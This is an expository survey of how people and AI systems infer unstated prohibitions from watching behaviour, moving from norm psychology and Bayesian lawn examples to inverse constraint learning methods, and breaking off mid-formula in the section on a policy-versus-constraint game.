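# Learning Unstated Prohibitions by Watching Others, in People and in AI

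## What an unstated prohibition is and why it is hard to see

An unstated prohibition is a rule that forbids something but has not been written down or explained to the people who have to follow it. Suppose a newcomer to a college sees everyone walk round the lawn in the middle of the court, though there is no sign or fence and cutting across would be shorter. After a morning of this, the newcomer will probably walk round too, and might tell the next arrival that walking on the grass isn't allowed. That may well be true, but the newcomer has only seen people walking on a path.

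People pick up many rules like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and notes that they shape conduct whether or not anyone codifies them. One example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. According to the entry, a learner has to see that a rule applies to some kind of conduct and then work out what the rule is. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how children and adults do this. Computer scientists now study it too, because robots and software agents increasingly work among people and other agents whose rules nobody has listed for them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test environment for AI agents, give the example of a care home, where a new member of staff has to find out where to walk without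 disturbing the residents and when it is all right to change the television channel. A care robot would have to find out the same things.

### An obligation shows as an act, a prohibition as a gap

An obligation requires people to do something. Where diners must return their trays, an onlooker sees people carry them across the room and can ask why they make the effort. When a prohibition keeps people off a lawn, the onlooker sees only what they do instead, and has to notice what did not happen. A woman who walks round the grass is not crossing it, but she is also not doing countless other things, such as singing, walking backwards or lying down on the gravel, and any of these could be forbidden. To consider a rule about the lawn, a newcomer must already have thought of crossing it as something the woman might have done.

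Prohibitions and obligations differ more in appearance than in logic. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) model norm learning among simulated agents who gather apples beside a river. They write a prohibition as an effect that certain actions must never have, such as putting the agent on a patch of apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, agents in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps. They point out that negation turns either form into the other.

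*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who has to get from a to d through either b or c. A ban on going from a to b then has the same effect as a duty to go from a to c. Likewise, if the path is the only other way through the college court, "keep off the grass" has the same effect as "use the path". Prohibitions are hardest to see when people have many alternatives, because no single act replaces the missing one.

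Punishment reverses the asymmetry between prohibitions and obligations. When a porter shouts at a student who has just stepped on the grass, the offending act comes right before the shout. But if a waiter scowls at a customer who was obliged to tip and didn't, an onlooker has to work out what the customer failed to do.

### Four reasons why nobody does something

An act may be missing because it is forbidden, unattractive, or impossible, or because nobody has thought of it. A newcomer watching people walk around a lawn would see the same thing if a rule kept them off, if the grass was wet and their shoes were good, if a low wire out of the newcomer's sight blocked the way, or if everyone had learned one route on their first day and never considered another.

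The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made most of these distinctions in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). He separated forbearing to do something from merely not doing it. It would be odd to say that someone forbears to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather. On von Wright's definition, a person forbears an act if he can do it on that occasion and does not. This is the weakest sense of the word, since it applies even to someone who is unaware of the opportunity. In a stronger sense, the person knows he could do the act. In a still stronger sense, he decides not to do it, and in the strongest, he decides this while feeling tempted, which is ordinarily called "abstaining".

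These grades sort the reasons fairly well. An impossible act involves no forbearance. People forbear an act they never thought of only in the weakest sense, and they forbear an unattractive one knowingly but without wanting to do it. A prohibition is easiest to see when people know they could cross the grass, would like to, and still go round. Temptation, meaning how likely people would be to do an act if nothing forbade it, is therefore very important. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, likewise remark that a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want.

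The fit is imperfect, though. A man on a diet abstains from cake in the strongest sense, but the only rule he is following is his own. A rule may also forbid something that nobody wants to do, and then obedience looks exactly like indifference. The reasons can also merge over time. Tan and Ong allow for norms that people have internalised, so that keeping them becomes part of what a person wants. Someone who has lived in the college for twenty years may no longer want to cross the grass because crossing it was forbidden.

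### Compliance, violations and sanctions

Tan and Ong open their paper with a cafeteria in a foreign country, where a visitor sees a tray-return point at the far end and no signs. One diner returns a tray there. Another leaves a tray on the table, and a third person loudly tells that diner off. The visitor has now seen compliance, a violation and a sanction. A sanction is any response that penalises a violation, from a frown or silence to exclusion or a fine.

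Compliance is usually the most plentiful evidence and the least specific. Li and colleagues write that compliant behaviour can narrow the space of candidate norms. If people who keep the rules use the gravel path all day, no rule forbids using it. That rules out some candidates, but the learner must still choose among the rest, including the possibility that there is no rule.

Seeing someone break a rule without consequence suggests that the rule doesn't exist. If someone walks across the grass and nothing happens, the natural guess is that walking there is allowed. If a porter shouts at them, the same walk becomes evidence that it is not. Li and colleagues call sanctions direct evidence of what a community treats as impermissible, but sanctions can be hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people tend to sanction one another through silence,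 avoidance or a withdrawal of cooperation, none of which conveys much information about the rule. Someone excluded from a conversation may know that something went wrong without knowing what. People may also punish behavior that breaks no group rule. Cranefield and colleagues include in their model a small chance that people punish for private reasons, such as malice or values that the rest of the group does not share.

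Sanctions also become rarer as more people obey a prohibition, which leaves less evidence to learn it from. Cranefield and colleagues observe that methods which infer rules from sanctions are difficult to apply where nearly everyone complies. Methods that instead look for states which everyone avoids, or always reaches, have had to assume that nearly everyone complies.

"Behaviour alone" means what a learner sees others do, without stated rules or visible sanctions. It includes compliance and any violations that nobody reacts to, though nothing shows the learner that these are violations. A frown is behaviour in the everyday sense, but the term excludes it because it expresses a judgement of what somebody did, and the dispute is over whether learners can learn prohibitions without such judgements. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) describes the visible side of norms as compliance,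 enforcement and commentary. The term also excludes commentary, such as gossip about who behaved badly, because it comes close to stating the rule.

### What people do and what people approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a study of littering, separates two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what most others do, such as eating lunch at noon in a certain office. An injunctive norm is what most others approve or disapprove of. People in that office would think badly of a colleague who ate someone else's lunch, for example. Cialdini and colleagues say the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do. The newcomer at the college has observed a descriptive norm and wants to know whether an injunctive norm is behind it.

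A regularity in behaviour does not show that a norm exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does regardless of whether they expect others to do the same. An account of norms based only on behaviour could not distinguish this habit from a shared rule of fairness. The entry also describes a norm that remained in force although the act it prescribed had almost disappeared. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their prey. Their efforts to avoid this obligation showed that the norm was still in force.

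### The same situation in the terms of machine learning

Researchers who want a machine to learn such rules describe the situation with a few terms. A state is how things stand at one moment, such as a student being at the north corner of the court at two minutes to ten. An action is something the agent can do next, such as stepping onto the grass, following the path or waiting. A reward is a number that represents how much an agent gains from an action or outcome. Reaching the lecture on time might add 10, and each extra minute of walking might subtract 1. Oldenburg and Tan's model uses the reward to represent an agent's individual desires and represents norms separately. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of someone's actions for a learner to learn from, such as the satellite-navigation log of one driver's journey across town.

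A constraint is the machine-learning counterpart of a prohibition: a limit on states or actions that holds whatever reward they would bring. A driver who stops at a red light however late she is treats the light as a constraint. A driver who weighs the fine against the minutes saved treats it as a cost. NormGym works in the second way. A newcomer there can make a forbidden move, and its reward for that step is

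reward = task reward − λω,

where ω is 1 if the move draws a sanction and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues set things up like this so that an agent cannot learn what is permitted just by finding out what is possible. Demonstrations on their own give no such protection. A wall and a rule can both keep a robot out of a corridor, and the recorded journeys may look the same.

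Inverse constraint learning is the attempt to infer constraints from demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the aim as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. Because the reward is known, the learner can calculate what the expert would have done without the constraint, and so how much the expert stood to gain by breaking it. Even then, there may be too little data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need a large number of demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately.

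### Four views, and where they part

Some researchers think a learner who reasons about motives can discover unstated prohibitions just by watching. If many people with different aims all avoid the same shortcut, and their desires don't explain why, a shared rule probably does. Tan and Ong propose that ordinary people reason this way, assuming that everyone in a setting shares its norms but that desires are personal, though the visitor in their paper also learns from scoldings. Oldenburg and Tan built agents that infer norms without any sanctions, from behaviour that appears to go against self-interest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI systems and institutions together, suggests that AI agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

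The opposing view is that conduct fits too many sets of rules to reveal which one is being followed. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, cite the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom for the distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. A toddler may push a piece one square forward on a board without playing any game, and someone who watches only the moves cannot tell whether the toddler is playing one. In statistics, this is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether even unlimited data of the available kind could single out the true rule. The two descriptions of the route from a to d are not identifiable, because no number of observed journeys would distinguish them.

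A third view is that learners succeed because they expect rules. Heyes traces its best-known form to Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who argued in 2006 that people have an inborn mechanism that detects cues to a local norm and infers its content. Heyes agrees that people have some ways of thinking specialised for norms, but thinks social interaction in childhood builds them. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe young children as eager to acquire norms and enforce them on others.

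The remaining view is that the evidence lies in sanctions. It comes from work by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who argue that a community's norms classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable and last because people punish unacceptable conduct. Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues both build on this work to study what they call normative competence, the ability to learn through interaction which rules a community enforces and to act on them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds a related view, based on expectations rather than punishment, that people follow a social norm if they believe that others will follow it and that others think it should be followed.

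The sharpest disagreement is over whether behaviour alone could determine the rule, even for a learner who knew exactly what everybody wanted. If it could not, the learner might also need a prior expectation of rules or a chance to see someone's reaction. These answers overlap. Oldenburg and Tan's agents assume from the start that the others share some set of norms, so they too expect rules, and the remaining disagreement is over how much that assumption contributes to learning.

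Researchers also disagree about the role of sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan treat them as further evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to comply with it, while Li and colleagues make observable sanctions part of the definition of a norm. If everyone at the college keeps off the lawn because they believe they must, but nobody would even frown at a person who crossed it, then there is a prohibition for the newcomer to discover under Oldenburg and Tan's definition but not under Li and colleagues'.

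## The view that watching is enough for a learner who reasons about motives

Walking round a lawn can take half a minute longer than crossing it. An onlooker who knows that the walkers are in a hurry can ask why they take the detour anyway, and a rule against crossing is one possible answer. Psychologists call this inverse planning, in which the observer works backwards from an action to the wants and drawbacks that would have made it sensible. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes the standard form, in which an observer who sees someone take a difficult route concludes that the goal was worth the effort. If the person avoids the route, the observer concludes that it had drawbacks.

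Babies reason similarly about physical obstacles. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for testing whether AI systems can reason about what others want and do, draws on findings that infants expect people and other agents to move efficiently. When infants see a figure jump and land behind a screen, they infer that something behind the screen was in its way. Those who think watching is enough see a prohibition as another kind of hidden obstacle, which a learner can find in much the same way.

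### The lawn in numbers

Suppose the newcomer to the college starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against walking on the grass. Without a rule, 80 per cent of people would cut across, because it is shorter and they are late. With a rule, 10 per cent would still do it. Five people come by, each deciding independently, and all of them walk round. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer's new belief should be

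P(rule | five walk round) = (0.05 × 0.9⁵) / (0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.99.

The top line is the chance that there is a rule and all five people keep it. The bottom line adds the chance that there is no rule and all five walk round anyway, which is small because 0.2⁵ is about 1 in 3,000. Each person is 4.5 times as likely to walk round if there is a rule (0.9 against 0.2), so the newcomer's belief that there is a rule rises from 5 per cent to 19, 52, 83, 96 and 99 per cent.

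If one of the five cuts across the grass, the learner's belief that there is a rule ends at about 73 per cent. Crossing is eight times as likely without a rule as with one, so one person on the grass more than cancels out one person on the path, but the four who stay on the path are still strong evidence of a rule.

Now suppose the grass is wet. Only 12 per cent of people would cross it without a rule, and 2 per cent with one. Seeing five people walk round it then raises the newcomer's belief in a rule from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent. The newcomer would have to see about 70 people in a row walk round to become as confident as they were after seeing five do so when the grass was dry.

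Temptation therefore carries the inference. A detour is evidence for a rule only to the extent that people would otherwise have gone straight across.

The newcomer also has to know how tempted people are to cross the grass. Suppose they can't tell whether the grass is wet or dry, and think each equally likely whether or not there is a rule. With the same figures as before, five detours raise their belief in a rule to 13 per cent, and twenty raise it to only 35 per cent. Wet grass would explain all the detours, so each extra detour is weaker evidence of a rule than it would be if the newcomer knew the grass was dry.

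People seem able to learn what others want. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschool children can infer a preference when someone's choices differ from what random picking would produce. But the newcomer can't use the same detours to establish both that the students want to cross the grass and that a rule stops them. The newcomer has to learn what the students want from other evidence, perhaps by watching them take short cuts across the grass in a public park.

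### Whether people reason this way

Tan and Ong tested whether ordinary people's judgements fit this sort of calculation. They showed 200 people in the United States two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper while walking down a city street. In each story an onlooker sees this and can either ask the person to put it right or say nothing.

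Some participants estimated how likely the rule was, how likely the characters were to want each outcome, and how likely the characters were to act in each way given the rule, their wants or both. A separate group of about 50 people per story judged how likely the rule and the wants were, given particular actions. Tan and Ong used the first participants' estimates as inputs to several models and compared the models' predictions with the second group's judgments. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

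| Model | How a rule affects conduct | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Directly, and by changing what people want | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Directly, without changing what people want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Only by changing what people want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | The model has no rule | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Rule only | The model has no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

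Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model. Participants thought that a rule changes what people want, and also what they do when their wants stay the same. The correlations support this model in the littering story but not in the tray story, where it did no better than a model with no rule. Tan and Ong suggest that the difference may come from the conflict between a prohibition and what people want. This explanation fits the lawn calculation. However, the correlations compare average answers to a handful of questions, and participants varied a good deal.

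In both stories, seeing a violation lowered people's belief in the rule, and seeing the onlooker object raised it again. The objection is a sanction, so only the first effect bears on learning from behaviour alone. The rules were also familiar, and many participants were certain of them before anyone in the story had acted, which left little room for compliance to raise their belief. The experiment shows people revising their confidence in rules they already knew. Tan and Ong recommended testing people in a setting so alien that they would have no idea what the norms were.

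*A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. In each of three experiments, 32 people watched groups of cartoon shapes move to the bottom corners of a screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. Before seeing any shape move, participants put the chance of a group norm at about 50 per cent. Seeing even one shape move in a straight line, while the others stayed still, raised their estimate. The animations showed no scolding, so participants could judge only from the movements.

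Bayesian predictions tracked the participants' judgements, but the predictions used the participants' own estimates of how likely the movements were with and without a norm. The match shows that their answers were fairly consistent with one another, but not that the estimates were right. The experiments also included no temptation, since the shapes had no evident reason to prefer jumping and gave nothing up by moving straight. When more of the group moved straight, participants also became more confident that the next shape wanted to do so, from 55 per cent when a quarter of the group did it to 74 per cent when all of it did. The model that best fitted their judgements treated norms and desires as independent influences. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that people can infer a norm without first inferring what anyone wants.

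People may sometimes do something simpler than reasoning about motives, such as counting, which is a problem for the view that such reasoning is what makes watching enough. In *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles*, Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 50 adults to watch a fictional freelancer choose between tasks, some paid and some unpaid, and judge how much the freelancer liked each task and cared about the job. They note that any behaviour by someone in a role can be explained by personal preference, the role, or both. A Bayesian model of the freelancer's choices correlated at 0.87 with people's judgements. A simple count of how often the freelancer chose each task correlated at 0.92, but the difference was not significant. The Bayesian model captured distinctions that the counts missed, and Baker and colleagues conclude that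 people mix simple shortcuts with more structured inference.

The most direct test of whether people reason about motives would vary how tempting an act is while keeping the observed conduct the same. Neither Tan and Ong nor Duan and colleagues did this. If people reason about motives, five detours round dry grass should convince them far more that walking on it is forbidden than five round wet grass, which walkers might avoid anyway. People who only count detours should find both equally convincing.

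### Agents that infer rules by planning

A programmer can build a learner that does reason about motives. Oldenburg and Tan did this in the apple-gathering world described earlier. After seeing the other agents act, their learner updates its belief in each candidate rule ν:

new belief in ν ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × old belief in ν.

Here a stands for the other agents' actions, s for the present state and h for what has happened so far. The term π is the probability that agents who knew and followed ν would act as these ones did, and corresponds to the 90 per cent in the lawn example. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the learner also works out how likely the actions were without the rule, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

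The learner obtains π by planning on the others' behalf. For each move an agent could make, it estimates Q, the total reward the agent could expect from then on, minus the penalty for breaking ν. It then assumes the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so a move worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Eating an apple is worth 1, each action carries a penalty of 0.01, and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. These rewards bring temptation into the calculation, because an agent that passes up an apple it could easily reach is behaving oddly unless a rule forbids taking it.

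Oldenburg and Tan make this manageable by assuming that the other agents know the rules for certain and plan to follow them, so their learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the rules. The learner also judges each of its 68 candidate rules separately, as if that rule were the only one in force, because 68 rules can combine in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. Its belief in each rule starts at 5 per cent, as with the rule about the lawn, and it adopts a rule once that belief reaches 95 per cent.

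In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, two prohibitions and three obligations. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while trial-and-error methods based on rewards and penalties had needed millions. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that there was no obligation, so its average confidence in the rule was still only about 0.4 after 300 steps.

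The learner also adopted many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had adopted were real. Those averages imply that it had adopted about thirteen rules, of which about four were real. A quarter of the way through the run, 47 per cent of its adopted rules were real, but it had found only a quarter of the real rules. With more watching, it adopted more real rules and more false ones. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, only 6 per cent of the rules the learner adopted were real.

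Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons. First, many of the candidate rules overlapped. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30 per cent polluted also satisfies a rule to clean it at 40 per cent, so a learner that judges the two rules separately can end up believing both. This error may do little harm. The second reason matters more for prohibitions. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, pollution never passed 55 per cent, and the learner concluded that agents must not move when pollution was above that level. Oldenburg and Tan call this prohibition "accidentally fulfilled", since the agents never had the chance to break it.

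*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a later model that learned a hidden driving norm from law-abiding drivers at a pedestrian crossing. About 81 possible situations never came up in the recorded driving. The model also learned which moves were permitted in those situations, but it needed an expert-written rule against being on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian. Algorithms that infer constraints from demonstrations also lack information about situations the demonstrations don't cover.

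### What a shared rule buys, and what happens in a mixed crowd

The lawn calculation treats all five walkers as evidence about one rule. If each walker had a private reason to keep off the grass, like the man on a diet who refuses cake, the newcomer would have only one observation about each reason. The newcomer's belief in any one walker's private rule would then rise only from 5 to 19 per cent. Assuming that everyone follows the same rule raises belief in that rule to 99 per cent. It also lets the newcomer predict how people they have never seen will behave.

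People seem to infer a norm even when a few of those they watch break it, as the calculation implies they should. Duan and colleagues varied how many of the four sample shapes moved in a straight line rather than jumped. In their third experiment, participants put the chance that moving straight was a norm at 32 per cent when a quarter of the shapes did so, 57 per cent when half did, 75 per cent when three quarters did, and 85 per cent when all did.

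The newcomer can go wrong when a rule applies to only some people. Suppose the college lets its fellows, the senior members, walk on the grass but forbids students to. The newcomer sees five students walk round and five fellows cut across. If they consider only a rule for everyone, with the same figures as before, their belief that the rule exists falls to about 0.3 per cent. If they consider a rule for students and set the fellows aside, it rises to 99 per cent. They have seen the same ten people in both cases, but in the second they have also used the gowns to tell fellows from students.

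People appear to think about rules in terms of roles. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that we interpret behaviour through the rules attached to roles as well as through individual minds. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw examples of people violating an unfamiliar rule in unfamiliar groups. They judged whom the rule covered from both the pattern of violations and what they knew about the groups, and a computational analysis suggested that they started with a bias towards broad rules. Unlike the newcomer at the college, though, these participants knew which acts were violations.

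When rules can apply to particular roles, a learner has less evidence for each rule. Oldenburg and Tan ran a version with six agents in which old agents died and were replaced by new ones who knew none of the rules. A prohibition on taking apples where few were left applied to everybody, and it survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations applied to particular roles, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The group eventually forgot all the obligations, even when agents lived for 600 steps. This was partly because the design had agents reconsider which rules to follow every ten steps, and they sometimes gave up on a duty halfway through.

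Prohibitions are not necessarily easier to learn. In *Learning how to behave*, people played a multiplayer game with computer-controlled players and picked up norms from how those players behaved. They learned active behaviours faster than omissions. Oldenburg and Tan's learner automatically considers every move the others could have made, which people may not do.

Learners who assume that they share rules with others can also create new ones. Oldenburg and Tan put together three learners that started with no rules, each assuming that the others might be following some. The learners tried out tentative rules, took one another's behaviour as evidence, and converged on a common set. Many of these rules served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which was among the ten that emerged most often.

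Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, thought this sort of result unacceptable in medicine. They changed the updating method and let their agents practise candidate norms and check them against the healthcare environment. The agents learned the two intended clinical protocols without becoming confident in any of 30 decoys. But they could test the rules themselves, so they weren't learning only by watching other agents.

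## How machines infer constraints from demonstrations

Oldenburg and Tan's learner chose among 68 rules that its designers had written. But someone who wants a robot to learn from recorded journeys may have only a map, a goal and the recordings. Inverse constraint learning infers the constraints by comparing the recordings with what people would have done if nothing were off limits.

Several later methods build on the formulation in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their learner begins with a nominal model, which describes the states, the actions, their effects and the rewards, but leaves out the unknown constraints. A nominal model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s² because its engine is weak. Scobee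 and Sastry count both as constraints, so their method does not distinguish rules from physical limits.

### The likeliest constraint

The learner also needs a theory of how people choose. Scobee and Sastry assume that people usually take good routes and occasionally take worse ones. The probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the total reward along the route and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every route the model allows. Oldenburg and Tan used the same exponential rule for single moves.

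A constraint removes some routes from the model, which makes the remaining routes more likely because their probabilities must still add up to one. The rewards are fixed, so the learner can make the recorded routes more likely only by ruling out others. It therefore looks for the constraint that removes the routes with the highest total probability without removing any that somebody took.

Suppose a courier can reach an office by an alley in two minutes, a street in three or a ring road in four. Each minute reduces the reward by one unit. Every recorded journey goes by the street. The table gives the probability of each route under four possible sets of bans. The last column, mismatch, measures how far these probabilities are from the recordings.

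| Banned routes | Alley (−2) | Street (−3) | Ring road (−4) | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Ring road | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Alley | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Alley and ring road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no bans, we would expect two thirds of couriers to take the alley. Banning the alley raises the probability that a courier takes the street from 0.24 to 0.73. Banning only the ring road makes little difference because, as with the wet grass, few people would have taken it anyway.

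However, the highest likelihood comes from banning both. Banning something nobody did never lowers the likelihood of the recordings, so likelihood alone gives the learner no reason to stop adding bans. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

Some of this is sensible. If only the alley were banned, about a quarter of couriers would take the ring road, so ten in a row on the street would be unusual. Those ten journeys are about 23 times as likely if both routes are banned as if only the alley is. But Scobee and Sastry give every set of constraints the same prior probability. A learner who began by giving each ban only a 5 per cent chance, like the newcomer at the college, would still be almost evenly divided after those ten journeys about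 whether the ring road was banned.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry consider restricting the learner to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets of them. They settle on adding simple constraints one by one and stopping early. Each simple constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

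1. It calculates what share of routes would use each state, action or feature, given the constraints it has already accepted.
2. It picks the one with the largest share that no demonstration used.
3. It calculates how much closer the model's predictions would come to the demonstrations if this were forbidden.
4. If the improvement is no greater than a chosen threshold, it stops. Otherwise it accepts the constraint and starts another round.

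The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies agree. In the courier example, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the street's probability, listed in the table as the mismatch. The algorithm bans the alley first, which cuts the mismatch from 1.41 to 0.31. Banning the ring road would remove the rest. The algorithm would stop after the alley with a threshold of 0.5, but would ban both with the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments.

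The result also depends on how consistently couriers choose faster routes. If each minute reduced their reward by three units, banning the alley alone would put 95 per cent of them on the street. Banning the ring road as well would reduce the mismatch by only 0.05, so the algorithm would leave it open.

This measure ignores the number of demonstrations, so one courier taking the street produces the same mismatch as a thousand couriers all taking it. Even with no bans, about one courier in four takes the street. If that courier's journey were the only recording, the algorithm would ban both other routes.

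The algorithm also cannot learn a rule that anyone in the recordings breaks. Seeing one person cut across the college lawn would make the newcomer less sure that a rule forbids it, but the algorithm would reject that rule entirely. Scobee and Sastry list this as a drawback because people often record journeys without marking which ones broke a rule.

### A grid, a forbidden move and 16 walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. Agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions, and earned more reward for shorter journeys. The true constraints were forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, which agents would trigger by acting from certain squares. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds and no false ones.

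The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move takes an agent away from the goal, so it would rarely appear in the recordings even if it were allowed. The omission does no harm to a robot making the same journey, but a robot sent from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would make the banned move constantly because it had not learned the ban.

Scobee and Sastry also found that a larger share of the inferred constraints were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could match the demonstrations closely while inferring many false constraints, as it would with the single courier. A close match is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are real.

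In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and first estimated the walkers' reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, because those already made walkers unlikely to enter the others. It also marked three empty squares. Lowering the threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, but could also have marked more empty squares.

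### Better paths that nobody took

A year earlier, Chou, Berenson and Ozay's *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had started from the stricter assumption that demonstrators choose the best path the constraints allow, or nearly the best. Any better path to the goal must then break a constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. In the courier example, this means the alley is off limits. The courier's not using the ring road is no evidence that it is forbidden, because a courier who was free to use it would still prefer the street.

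The algorithm takes a random walk through the set of possible paths that are more efficient than the demonstration. Each path it finds must contain at least one unsafe place, but the path alone doesn't identify which. A path through five unfamiliar squares might include only one that is unsafe. The algorithm therefore also changes small parts of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. If changing a single point makes the path more efficient, the new point must be unsafe.

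Chou and colleagues show how much a learner gains by considering the more efficient paths that a demonstrator passed up. Their example is a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Each of the 25 squares could be safe or unsafe, so there are about 34 million possible maps. One demonstration shows that the squares it crosses are safe, which leaves 262,144 maps. Considering the more efficient paths as well reduces this to 11,648. After four demonstrations, the safe squares alone leave 256 maps. The more efficient paths reduce these to three, and further demonstrations on that grid could not narrow them down.

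This reasoning is reliable only if the assumption about the demonstrator holds. A courier who takes the street out of habit would lead the learner to conclude that the alley is forbidden. Chou and colleagues relaxed the assumption for recordings of people steering a simulated car. If a driver's path had a cost of 100, they treated any path with a cost below 90 as certainly unsafe, one with a cost of 95 as unsafe with probability 0.5, and one with a cost of 100 as giving no evidence. Their estimates were less accurate in this experiment than in their others. Scobee and Sastry criticized Chou and colleagues for offering no principled way to rank the remaining maps, which Scobee and Sastry's own likelihoods were meant to provide.

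### Learning a constraint with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm examines states and actions one by one and requires a model of what every action does. That is impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds that vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed).

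Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while obeying the network's current constraints. Then the network's numbers are lowered where the agent went but the expert did not. Another term in the training pushes all the numbers towards 1, which favours forbidding as little as possible. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The expert takes the longer bridge. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can still conclude that it should avoid the shorter bridge, without knowing why.

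The test used simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards but were forbidden to go more than three units behind the starting line. The robots had a strong incentive to break this rule. Those trained with the method earned as much reward as the expert and learned to stay within the limit, but so did those trained with a rival method adapted from imitation learning, which trains agents to behave like an expert.

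On its training task, a learner that has found the expert's constraint can behave just like one that has picked up the expert's habits. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a rival by transferring the constraints each had learned from a four-legged robot to a different robot with a different task, and to the same robot with two legs disabled. With the constraints from their own method, both robots reached expert-level reward. With the rival's constraints, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints, apparently because too much was off limits.

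### A game between a policy and a constraint player

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, described the same alternation as a game. One player chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, and tries to earn reward. The other chooses a constraint c, which charges a cost for certain states and actions. It looks for the c that best separates the policies so far from the expert:

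next c = the c that maximises the average of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

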